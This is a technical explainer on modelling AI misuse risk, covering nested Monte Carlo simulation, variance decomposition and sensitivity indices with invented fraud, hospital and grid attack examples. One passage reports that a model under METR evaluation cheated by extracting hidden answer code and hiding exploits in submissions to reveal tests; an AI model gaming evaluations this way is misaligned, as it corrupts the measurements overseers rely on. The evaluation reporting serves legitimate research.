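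The question specifies the harm but not the attacker or the method, so each expert has to assume both. They can therefore account for things that SaferAI's equation omits, such as defenders reacting to a wave of attacks. But two experts who both answer 1.5% may be imagining quite different attacks. Murray and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in deciding how finely to divide an attack, since narrow questions are easier to answer but leave out routes that an expert might have included in a broader estimate.

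SaferAI's interval has a more definite but narrower meaning. It is the range of expected damage that these experts consider plausible if a syndicate of this kind attacks firms of this size by this method, the attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, defenders don't improve in response, and the equation is right.

Suppose the interval for added damage with unrestricted access is $2 million to $8 million a year. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the AI, and the attackers were otherwise alike, the interval would be $1 million to $4 million. Running more draws of the original simulation would not produce the second interval, because every draw assumes unrestricted access.

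## Nested Monte Carlo simulation

SaferAI's interval keeps the scenario fixed and leaves out chance variation from year to year. An analyst can include both, and keep them separate, by putting one sampling loop inside another. In the standard version, the outer loop draws unknown values, such as the true success rate of a type of attack, and the inner loop draws things that vary, such as which attacks succeed in a particular year. Exposure assessors usually call this two-dimensional Monte Carlo.

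### Two loops

The invented hospital scenario had 50 attacks a year and $10 million of damage per successful attack. In the invented trial, 80 of the 400 people with the AI model succeeded, so if the result carries over to hospitals, the true success rate probably lies between 16% and 24%.

The outer loop draws one rate from that range, say 17%. The inner loop then simulates 1,000 years of 50 attacks each, using the 17% rate for every attack, and the analyst sorts the years by damage. This gives a curve showing how often yearly damage exceeds any given amount. The outer loop then draws another rate, say 22%, and the same steps produce another curve. After 1,000 outer draws, the analyst has 1,000 curves. The table gives two points on each of three of these curves.

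| True success rate | Damage in a median year | Damage not exceeded in 19 years out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | $80 million | $120 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $150 million |
| 24% | $120 million | $170 million |

Differences down a column come from not knowing the success rate, and differences along a row come from luck. A larger trial would bring the curves closer together but leave each one about as wide as before. A single loop that drew a new success rate for every simulated year would give only one curve, on which damage stays within $150 million in 19 years out of 20. Someone using that curve to size an emergency fund would not learn that the right figure could be $120 million or $170 million, or that further testing could reduce this uncertainty.

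The analyst has to decide which loop each quantity belongs in, which is not always obvious. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty as a modelling choice. Suppose half of all attackers succeed 10% of the time and the other half 30%. If a different attacker carries out each of 50 attacks, skill belongs in the inner loop, and the number of successes has a standard deviation of 2.8. If a single group of unknown skill carries out all 50, skill belongs in the outer loop, and the standard deviation is 5.7. The average is ten successes in both cases.

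Users of standard software have to classify inputs as variable or uncertain before they run a simulation. In an example for Crystal Ball, a spreadsheet tool from Oracle, the user models the cancer risk from a toxic waste site and lists body weight and daily water intake as variability. The tool then starts by drawing a set of values for the inputs listed as uncertain.

### From reactors to waste sites

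The method has its roots in nuclear safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and highlights the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. That study was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work back from a failure to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forward from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. Analysts assign a probability to each branch and combine them into an estimate for the whole accident. Because those probabilities are also uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed showing a family of risk curves instead of a single one.

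Exposure assessors developed the distinction further in the 1990s. The bibliography in Oracle's *Two-Dimensional Simulation* lists a 1994 paper by Hoffman and Hammonds on the need to distinguish lack of knowledge from variability, and two 1996 papers on how to simulate both. EPA's 1997 *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* has a section on evaluating variability and uncertainty.

EPA's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), its guidance on probabilistic analysis for hazardous waste sites, describes a tiered approach in which analysts move to more complex methods only when the decision requires them. The hospital analyst, for example, did not need nesting to compare the added damage with the regulator's $10 million limit, because even the bottom of the simple interval was $25 million.

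EPA has used two-dimensional simulation where the decision called for it. Its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) includes studies of children's exposure to arsenic from treated wood, exposure to ozone, and a parasite in public water supplies. Because the two loops are separate, analysts can give one uncertainty range for the person with median exposure and another for someone at the 95th percentile.

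EPA's national model of hazardous waste disposal, 3MRA, has more layers. EPA's *Taxonomies for Probabilistic Assessment* gives an example of its output: 90% of the people near a site are safe, at 95% of sites, with 98% probability. The 90% and the 95% reflect real differences between people and between sites, while the 98% is the confidence in the prediction. Similarly, in the hospital example, there is at least a 97% probability that damage will stay at or below $170 million in 19 years out of 20.

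### A third loop for the scenario

These methods still take the scenario as given. EPA wrote in its 2014 paper that there was "no formalized methodology" for treating scenario uncertainty quantitatively and that assessors tended to use qualitative methods. It suggested, however, that assessors could restate decisions about what to include as hypotheses about which pathways contribute significantly to the risk. An analyst willing to weight these hypotheses can then add an outermost loop over them.

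Suppose an analyst expects a new AI model to enable mainly one kind of attack but does not know which. The candidates are fraud against small firms, ransomware against hospitals and sabotage of a power grid, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (Whether anyone can justify such weights is a separate dispute.) The simulation would look like this:

```
for each scenario s in (fraud, hospitals, grid):
    repeat 1,000 times:                    # what nobody knows
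        draw the parameter values for s
        repeat 1,000 times:                # what really varies
            simulate one year of attacks
            record the harm
        sort the 1,000 years into one curve
    store the family of 1,000 curves for s
give each year in s a weight of w[s] / 1,000,000
combine the weighted years from all scenarios
```

This comes to 3 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 3 million simulated years. The computer runs every scenario equally often, and the analyst applies the weights only at the end, so a year from the grid scenario counts a sixth as much as a year from the fraud scenario. The analyst can therefore try other weights without running the simulation again. Keeping the three families of curves is also useful, because the combined distribution does not show which results came from which scenario.

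### Splitting the variance

The analyst can then calculate how much of the total spread comes from not knowing the scenario. Let wₛ be the weight of scenario s, mₛ its mean result and vₛ its variance, and let m = Σ wₛmₛ be the overall mean. A result Y from scenario s differs from the overall mean by (Y − mₛ) + (mₛ − m). Squaring this gives

(Y − m)² = (Y − mₛ)² + 2(Y − mₛ)(mₛ − m) + (mₛ − m)²

Averaged over all the results in scenario s, the first term on the right is vₛ. The middle term is zero, because results in that scenario fall above and below mₛ by equal amounts on average. The last term is the same for every result in the scenario. Taking the weighted average over scenarios gives

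total variance = Σ wₛvₛ + Σ wₛ(mₛ − m)²

which is the average variance within scenarios plus the variance between scenario means.

Estimates of harm often span several orders of magnitude, so suppose the analyst works with the base-10 logarithm of yearly harm in millions of dollars. The means are 1 for fraud, 2 for hospitals and 3 for the grid, corresponding to median harms of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each scenario has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of its results are within a factor of about three of its median.

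The overall mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The variance between scenarios is 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.45, and the average variance within them is 0.5² = 0.25. Scenario uncertainty therefore accounts for 0.45 of the total variance of 0.70, or 64%.

Applying the same formula within each scenario separates the variance contributed by the two inner loops. If uncertain parameters contribute 0.16 of the 0.25 and year-to-year variation contributes 0.09, the shares of the total are 64% for the scenario, 23% for parameters and 13% for variability. Knowing every parameter perfectly would reduce the variance only from 0.70 to 0.54, whereas learning which scenario is right would reduce it to 0.25.

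These percentages are much less stable than they look. The table shows what happens to the scenario's share under other assumptions.

| Case | Variance within scenarios | Variance between scenarios | Share between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Weights 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Grid scenario removed, other weights rescaled | 0.25 | 0.22 | 47% |
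| Original weights, harm in billions of dollars | 1.07 | 0.32 | 23% |

Changing only the scenario weights halves the share. Removing the grid scenario lowers the share to 47% and the total variance from 0.70 to 0.47. An analyst who never thought of an attack on the grid would therefore report a narrower range and seem better informed than one who did.

When harm is measured in dollars, assuming the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the scenario's share drops to 23%, but the choice of scenario still has a large effect on expected harm. Expected harm is $19 million a year for fraud, $194 million for hospitals and $1.94 billion for the grid. The weighted average is about $264 million, and the grid scenario accounts for 74% of it. Without that scenario, expected harm would be $78 million.

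The share is low because dollar variance depends mostly on the largest results. Harm in the grid scenario is often a few hundred million dollars and occasionally many billions, and this spread, which the formula counts as variance within a scenario, makes up three-quarters of the total. Both percentages are correct. The logarithmic figure, 64%, measures how much of the uncertainty about the order of magnitude comes from the scenario, while the dollar figure, 23%, is dominated by the most expensive years.

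A regulator may find the probability of exceeding a limit more useful than either. With the original weights, the probability that yearly harm exceeds $1 billion is about 5.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the grid scenario. The probability falls to 0.8% if the analyst leaves out the grid scenario, and to 0.7% with weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

All of this assumes that only one of the scenarios will turn out to be right. If fraud, attacks on hospitals and attacks on the grid will all happen in the same year, the analyst should add the harms instead of weighting them. Expected harm is then $19 million + $194 million + $1.94 billion, or about $2.15 billion, eight times the weighted figure. Criminals and states can carry out all nine of SaferAI's scenarios at once, so those harms should be added too.

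When adding scenarios together, the analyst must also draw anything they share, such as the AI model's true capability, once and use the same value in every scenario. Otherwise errors partly cancel, as they do between the steps of a single attack, and the total looks too certain. Accounting for every such link is hard. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that could be correlated and ten parameters form 45, and that in most current models, parameters are assumed to be independent.

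### Noise from short inner loops

A simulation estimates each mean from a limited number of runs, and the random error in those estimates makes the means look further apart than they are. Let B be the true variance between the means, W the average variance within each inner loop, and n the number of inner runs per outer draw. If the runs are independent, the variance of the estimated means is, on average,

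B + W / n

so the correction is to subtract W / n, with W estimated from the inner runs themselves.

In the hospital example, luck gives the yearly number of successes a variance of about 8, and uncertainty about the success rate adds 1. If each inner loop simulated ten years, the estimated means would have a variance of 1 + 8/10 = 1.8, so the variance due to uncertainty about the success rate would look 80% larger than it is. With 1,000 years per loop, the variance would be 1.008, and the correction would hardly matter.

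The same thing happens to the variance between scenarios, but the formula changes slightly when the analyst runs every scenario on a fixed list instead of drawing scenarios at random. The amount to subtract is then

Σ wₛ(1 − wₛ)eₛ²

where eₛ is the standard error of the estimated mean for scenario s. The factor 1 − wₛ is there because an error in one scenario's mean also shifts the overall mean in the same direction. With ten independent results per scenario, the logarithmic variance between scenarios would come out at about 0.464 instead of 0.45, and the dollar variance would be about 30% too high.

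In the full simulation, each scenario has a million simulated years but only 1,000 sets of parameter values, and eₛ depends mainly on the number of sets. Here eₛ² is about 0.16/1,000, which is negligible. If it were larger, the analyst would have to draw more sets of parameter values, because adding years to each inner loop would barely reduce it.

The correction applies only to the variance, so the curves remain too spread out if the inner loops are short. It can also produce a negative estimate when the true variance between means is close to zero, which is a sign that the analyst needs more runs. EPA treated this sampling error in 3MRA as a matter of computational precision, separate from the accuracy of the predictions, and used a computer cluster for the work.

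### Cost and rare events

Three million runs take 50 minutes at one millisecond each, but 35 days at one second each. A risk equation is quick to calculate, so computing time becomes a serious problem mainly when each run involves an AI model attempting a task, or when the harm comes from very rare events.

Suppose an attack that causes $1 billion of damage happens on average once every 1,000 years, and the analyst knows this rate exactly. Expected damage is $1 million a year. But an inner loop of 1,000 simulated years has a 37% chance of containing no attack, which gives an estimate of zero. Other loops contain one, two or three attacks and give estimates of $1 million, $2 million or $3 million a year. The family of curves would make the rate look very uncertain, even though it is known exactly.

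Even very large samples leave a wide margin of error when events are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs of a language model. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000.

Skipping the inner loop saves the most computation. If the decision depends only on expected damage, the analyst can multiply attempts, probability and damage directly for each set of parameter values, as SaferAI does. This removes the inner loop's sampling noise but loses the information about bad years.

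If bad years matter, the analyst can use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the simulation and gives each occurrence less weight to compensate. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The analyst simulates it with a 10% chance of success and counts each success as one-hundredth of a success. A thousand runs then contain about 100 successes instead of one, and the typical error in the estimated rate falls from about 100% to about 10%.

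Such weights can also avoid the need to repeat the inner loop. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes a method for planning experiments in which one set of inner samples is drawn and then reweighted for each outer draw. The hospital analyst could simulate 1,000 years at a success rate of 20% and reweight them to represent 16% or 24%. This would work badly for a rate of 60%, because years with 30 successful attacks would almost never appear in the original sample.

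Subset simulation, which engineers have used on structures for over two decades, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It selects the tenth of runs that come closest to failure, generates new runs starting from those, selects the closest tenth again, and repeats. *SCARCE* (2026), which adapts the technique to AI systems, says that plain sampling usually needs 100/P runs for an event of probability P. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 100 million runs, while subset simulation needs about six levels, or 6,000 runs at 1,000 per level.

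The saving depends on a good measure of how close each run came to failure. For a cyberattack, the analyst might count the steps completed. But an attacker who buys a stolen password may skip the early steps and still succeed, and a simulation that concentrates on attacks with many completed steps could miss this route.

### AI risk models so far

No published AI risk model appears to use true nesting, although a less visible one may exist. Murray and colleagues left nesting out to keep a first version simple and easy to interpret, not because they thought it unsuitable.

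Adding an inner loop to SaferAI's model would require new estimates as well as more computing. SaferAI tells its simulated experts that an attacker's chance of success varies with skill and with the target's defences, then asks them for the average across all attempts. Their answers belong in the outer loop. The analyst could use them to simulate luck, by drawing which attacks succeed in a given year, but would also need estimates of how much skill, defences and damage vary between attacks.

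Each draw in SaferAI's simulation uses a single expert, so an analyst could group the existing draws by expert and apply the variance formula to the groups, without new data or runs. The variance between groups would measure how much the experts disagree, and the variance within them would measure how unsure each expert is.

Other proposals are no closer to nesting. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes a single loop in which each run draws one value for every part of a scenario. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with a proposal from some of the same researchers to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. The network can represent different forms of uncertainty separately. This would be a good basis for nested loops, but it is not the same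 as running them. MAP-AI, the framework in *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), also separates sources of uncertainty, but it tests how an AI system behaves and does not estimate harm from misuse.

### What another loop cannot supply

Nested simulation can show how much of the spread comes from each source if the list of scenarios, the weights and the distributions are right. It cannot test the list. In the two-scenario version of the example, the analyst could not have learned from the results that the grid was missing.

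An analyst could try to allow for the gap by adding a scenario called "something else" with a weight of 0.05 and scaling down the other weights so that they all sum to 1. But the analyst would also have to make up a figure for how much harm "something else" would do. If its median is $100 million, expected harm across all the scenarios is about $260 million a year, almost the same as before. If its median is $10 billion, expected harm is about $1.2 billion a year. Running the simulation for longer would only calculate the consequences of the made-up figure more precisely.

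## Sensitivity analysis when one input is a choice of scenario

Splitting the variance of a nested simulation is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which only measures how uncertain a result is. Sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty, so that researchers can study the ones that matter and hold the others constant. Most methods assume that every input is a number with a range, but a scenario is a category, which some methods handle better than others.

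### Changing one input at a time

The commonest approach is to hold every input at its central value, move one of them to its lowest and highest values, put it back, and repeat with the next:

Δᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ at its highest, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ at its lowest, …, xₙ)

Changing one input while keeping the others fixed shows how much that input affects the result. The effect is easy to interpret because only that input can have caused it.

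A scenario has no highest or lowest value, so the analyst has to swap one scenario for another, which changes several numbers together. In the first invented example, the added harm was $2 million a year for small firms and $50 million for hospitals. Changing one number at a time gives results that describe neither small firms nor hospitals. Starting from small firms, changing only the attempts from 1,000 to 50 gives $0.1 million, and changing only the damage per success from $20,000 to $10 million gives $1 billion.

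The method also misses interactions. Suppose a developer relies on identity checks and monitoring, and either one alone would stop an attack. If both work in the central case, switching off either one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. The analyst never switches off both, which would let the attack through.

Saltelli and colleagues use a geometric argument to criticise changing one input at a time. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre never gets near the corners. They calculate that with ten inputs, the method leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. The percentage exaggerates the method's disadvantage a little, since any finite sample leaves most of a ten-dimensional space empty. But a random sample changes inputs together, so it can detect interactions.

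A review of 280 highly cited papers accepts changing one input at a time for linear models, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. About a third of the papers used this method for sensitivity analysis, but fewer than a tenth had a model that was clearly linear. The AI risk equation multiplies its inputs, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum, and the method then works tolerably well within one scenario. It stops working once the scenario is itself an input, because the scenario determines the ranges of all the others.

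### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the result when all the inputs vary together. For an input Xᵢ and a result Y, the two main ones are

first-order index: Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E(V(Y | every input except Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

where E is a mean and V a variance. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except Xᵢ. It is larger when Xᵢ interacts with other inputs.

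Suppose the developer's two defences, monitoring and identity checks, each fail 10% of the time, independently, and an attack that gets past both costs $100 million. Each defence then has a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. Finding out whether the monitoring works removes little uncertainty on average, because the identity checks will probably hold anyway. But if the analyst already knew that the identity checks had failed, the only remaining uncertainty would be whether the monitoring works. The analyst should therefore use the first-order index to choose what to study first, and check that an input's total index is close to zero before dropping it from the model.

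*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) lists two drawbacks of the method: it requires independent inputs and can need a vast number of runs. The usual sampling scheme takes (d + 2) × n runs for d inputs and n samples, so four inputs and 1,000 samples require 6,000 runs.

The indices also depend on the input ranges the analyst assumes. Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, found that the first-order indices for a risk model with seven uncertain inputs summed to 94%. When he widened all the input distributions without changing the equation, the sum fell to 57%, so interactions now accounted for a large part of the variance.

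### Two scenarios with different research priorities

This example uses two scenarios, fraud against small firms and ransomware against hospitals, with new invented numbers. The table gives the standard deviation of each uncertain quantity in base-10 logarithms, where 0.3 is roughly a factor of two. Variances add within a scenario, so each quantity's share of the variance is its squared standard deviation divided by the sum of the squares. For attempts in the fraud scenario, the share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 67%.

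| Quantity | Fraud: standard deviation | Fraud: share of variance | Hospitals: standard deviation | Hospitals: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.4 | 67% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Probability of success | 0.2 | 17% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Harm per success | 0.2 | 17% | 0.6 | 88% |

An analyst who works on fraud should find out how many attempts there are, because knowing the exact number would narrow the 90% range for yearly harm from a factor of 6.4 on either side of the median to a factor of 2.9. For attacks on hospitals, knowing the number of attempts would narrow the range only from a factor of 11.3 to 11.0, while a study of what the attacks cost would narrow it to 2.3.

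The same problem arises in hydrology. In *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis for multiple scenarios and models*, Dai and Ye (2015) studied a hypothetical aquifer under wet, average and dry futures. In one of their four models, precipitation had a total sensitivity index of 22% for the water level in the wet scenario and 6% in the dry one. The choice of model mattered even more, since the index in the dry scenario was 93% in another model.

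They propose averaging over scenarios. If wₛ is the weight of scenario s, Vₛ the variance within it and Vᵢₛ the part due to input i, the averaged first-order index is

Σ wₛVᵢₛ / Σ wₛVₛ

With equal weights for fraud and hospitals, the averaged index is 26% for attempts, 12% for the probability of success and 62% for harm per success. These figures would suit a funder with one research budget for both problems. They would mislead someone concerned only with fraud, since harm per success ranks first mainly because of the hospital scenario. The averaged index also leaves out the variance between scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of scenario matters.

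To measure that, the analyst has to make the scenario an input. This seems to break the rule that inputs must be independent, since the number of attempts depends on the scenario. One way round this is to draw a percentile for attempts and then look up the value at that percentile in the scenario the simulation has drawn. The scenario is a categorical input, which is easy to sample. *GP+* (2023), a software library, draws random numbers and assigns them to the category's levels.

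Suppose the median harm is $10 million a year for fraud and $100 million for hospitals, and the two scenarios have equal weights.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 43% | 54% |
| Attempts | 11% | 15% |
| Probability of success | 7% | 7% |
| Harm per success | 28% | 35% |

The scenario's total index is higher because the scenario also changes how strongly attempts and harm per success affect the result. If both scenarios had the same median, the scenario's first-order index would be zero, since that index depends only on averages, but its total index would still be 19%.

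All these percentages depend on the scenario weights, as the variance shares did in the nested simulation. The scenario's first-order index falls from 43% with equal weights to 26% with weights of 0.9 for fraud and 0.1 for hospitals. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) examines the same problem for assumed input distributions in general.

### Borgonovo's delta

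Variance is only one summary of a distribution, and a decision may depend on another, such as the chance of a very bad year. Borgonovo therefore proposed an index that compares whole distributions:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result, and f(y | Xᵢ) is the density once the analyst knows Xᵢ. The integral is the area between the two curves, so delta measures the average shift in the distribution from learning Xᵢ, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. The inputs don't have to be independent.

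The choice of index can change how the inputs rank. On a standard test function with three inputs, Borgonovo found that the first input had the largest first-order index (0.39, against 0.29 for the second), while the second had the largest delta (0.39, against 0.33 for the first). The third had a first-order index of only 0.02 but a delta of 0.28, so an analyst who relied on the first-order index would have wrongly dismissed it.

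Delta handles a scenario without any special treatment, because the analyst only needs the distribution of results in each one:

δ(scenario) = ½ Σ wₛ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | s)| dy

With few scenarios, however, this measure can't reach 1. Its maximum is 1 − Σ wₛ², even if the scenarios' results never overlap, and for two scenarios of equal weight that is 0.5. In the example of fraud and hospitals the measure is about 0.31, which is modest compared with 1 but less so compared with the maximum.

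Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the four factors in SaferAI's equation: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. They did this for each of their nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, so they conclude that all four contribute similarly.

One factor can dominate even when its delta is well below 1. In the hospital example, harm per success accounts for 88% of the variance, but its delta is only about 0.6, compared with about 0.05 for attempts. Deltas well below 1 therefore don't show that the four factors contribute similarly, which depends on how close their deltas are to each other.

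### Shapley attribution

SaferAI used a different method to find out where the increase in harm comes from. Shapley attribution divides a change among its causes by switching them on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(after switching on i) − f(just before)]

In the small-firm example from the start, AI raised attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 and the probability of success from 10% to 20%, so yearly harm rose from $2 million to $6 million. If attempts rise first, they add $1 million and the success rate then adds $3 million. In the other order, each adds $2 million. Averaging over the two orders gives $1.5 million for attempts and $2.5 million for the success rate, which add up to the full $4 million increase.

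Murray and colleagues apply this to the logarithm of harm, where the order makes no difference and the formula reduces to

φᵢ = log(factor i with AI / factor i without AI)

using the mean of each factor. They then divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, so that scenarios are comparable. A factor that falls with AI gets a negative score.

None of the four factors was the largest contributor in every scenario. The same factor could be crucial in one scenario and insignificant, or even negative, in another. The only consistent result was that attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts gave reasons for this, including a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

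The importance of individual attack steps also varied between scenarios. SaferAI divides attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Getting into the network was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative score in some. Some of this variation may be an artefact of the simulated experts' habit of narrowing their ranges. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell. The evidence that the leading factor differs between scenarios is therefore weaker than it would be from nine separate results.

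These scores also divide up a change in expected harm, not the uncertainty about it. If researchers knew that AI exactly doubles the success rate, that factor could account for most of the uplift but none of the uncertainty.

SaferAI calculated delta and the Shapley scores separately within each scenario, so the choice of scenario never varied within a simulation. An input that doesn't vary adds nothing to the spread of the results, however much it would matter if it did. The indices therefore can't show how the results would change if the analyst replaced ransomware with espionage, or left one of them out.

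| Method | What it measures | How it handles a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Change in the result when one input moves | Compares scenarios in pairs; dependent numbers must change together |
| Sobol, first-order | Variance removed by learning the input | Needs weights; compares only the scenarios' means |
| Sobol, total | Variance left when only this input is unknown | Needs weights; includes interactions |
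| Borgonovo's delta | Average shift in the whole distribution | Needs weights; the maximum depends on them |
| Shapley attribution | Each factor's part in a change | Needs a starting and a final scenario, and a block of numbers that switch together |

### Choices that have no probability

Some choices are hard to weight by probability. An analyst can debate how likely an attack on a hospital is, but a scoring rule defines what a test measures, so it has no probability of being true.

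METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and elsewhere it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR (2026) gives time-horizon estimates for three ways of treating the attempts in which the model cheated.

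| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Changing the rule can change the estimate by a factor of more than 23. The interval under the standard rule spans only a factor of eight, and both other estimates lie outside it.

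The rule also affects the interval's width. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most informative about a capable model, and the interval then spans a factor of almost 900. The uncertainty under that rule is far larger than the difference between the rules.

Each rule is defensible for some purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done properly. For an analyst of cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is a sign of relevant skill, although hours of software work measure that skill poorly. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, so its conclusion didn't depend on the scoring rule.

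Analytic choices don't always have such large effects. In March, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve changed its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR's uncertainty intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and most reasonable choices gave estimates inside them. METR thought that the selection of tasks, which the intervals account for, was a larger source of uncertainty than the analytic choices.

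### Which combinations cross the threshold

A decision-maker often doesn't need a full breakdown of the variance. If the decision depends on a threshold, the analyst can calculate the result for every combination of choices, without assigning weights, and list the combinations whose results cross the threshold.

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 are an example. One choice is whether to include publicly available test tasks, which a model might have seen in training. Another is whether to correct for errors in the estimated task lengths. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards at a horizon of eight hours.

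| Tasks | Correction for errors in task length | Time horizon | Over eight hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| Private only | No | 7 h 11 min | No |
| All | Yes | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Private only | Yes | 5 h 20 min | No |

One of the four combinations crosses the threshold, but this doesn't mean the probability of crossing is 25%, because the combinations aren't equally credible and the list would be different if METR had examined other choices. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, which is a reason to keep them. The correction is also very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the threshold were five hours, all four combinations would cross it, so nobody would need to decide whether to keep the public tasks or apply the correction.

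The threshold also determines which kind of uncertainty matters. If the threshold is eight hours, all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above it, and the main doubt is whether the true value under the standard rule is closer to five hours, the bottom of its interval. More test data could reduce that doubt. If the threshold were 50 hours, the whole interval under the standard rule would be below it and the other two estimates above it, so the decision would depend on the scoring rule.

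The same test works for harm. In the first invented example, the regulator would tolerate $10 million a year in added damage. The analyst has to choose a target and a baseline for the uplift, and decide whether the model is open to the public or only to vetted users. We assume vetting cuts the added harm to a tenth. The table gives the added harm in millions of dollars a year, with the 95% interval from the trial's sampling error.

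| Target and access | Baseline: search engine | Baseline: last year's AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, vetted users | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.1 (0 to 0.2) |
| Small firms, public | 2 (1 to 3) | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Hospitals, vetted users | 5 (2.5 to 7.5) | 2.5 (0 to 5) |
| Hospitals, public | 50 (25 to 75) | 25 (−1 to 51) |

For six of the eight combinations, the whole interval is below the limit, so a larger trial would be wasted on them. For the combination of hospitals, public access and a search-engine baseline, the whole interval is above the limit. If the baseline is instead last year's AI model, the interval includes the limit, and more participants could show whether the result is above or below it.

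The analyst has to vary the choices together, for the reason Saltelli and colleagues give. Someone who started from small firms, vetted users and a search engine, and changed one choice at a time, would get results of $5 million, $2 million and $0.1 million, and would never see one above the limit. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 combinations, and with a simple equation the analyst can easily calculate them all.

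## Which uncertainty is larger where both have been measured

Few researchers have published figures dividing a forecast's variance between scenario uncertainty and other sources, and some of the best-known comparisons are about something other than scenarios and parameters. When the statistician David Draper divided the variance of a real forecast, scenario uncertainty contributed about as much as another source. Analysts often expect the choice of scenario to matter more than the numbers inside it, and Draper himself wrote of oil-price forecasts that scenario uncertainty "might be expected to dominate".

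### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University convened 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten economic models under each of 12 scenarios, which differed in their assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Their report focused on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the average prediction for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between the ten models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Governments and companies had by then invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like this one.

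Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recalculated the forecast using a weighted combination of all 12 scenarios. The forum had not estimated how far off each model's prediction might be, so he assumed a standard deviation of a quarter of the predicted price. He split the variance of the combined forecast, 895, into three parts.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share |
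|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | About 40% |
| Differences between models in the same scenario | 363 | About 40% |
| Error in each model's prediction (assumed) | 178 | About 20% |

The last row is largely a guess, but if it changed, the first two would still be nearly equal. The more serious limitation is that parameter uncertainty has no row, because each model gave only one prediction per scenario. The split therefore compares scenario uncertainty with model uncertainty, and can't show whether either is larger than parameter uncertainty.

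The scenarios' 40% share also depends heavily on one of the 12, which combined a drop in OPEC's oil production with another of the forum's scenarios. Its average predicted price was $121, and Draper gave it a weight of only 0.04. The overall mean was about $46, so this scenario contributes 0.04 × (121 − 46)² = 225 to the variance between scenarios, almost two-thirds of that variance. If the forum had left it out and Draper had rescaled the other weights, the variance between scenarios would have fallen to about 125 and its share to about 28%. The total variance would have halved, because the models also disagreed most in this scenario.

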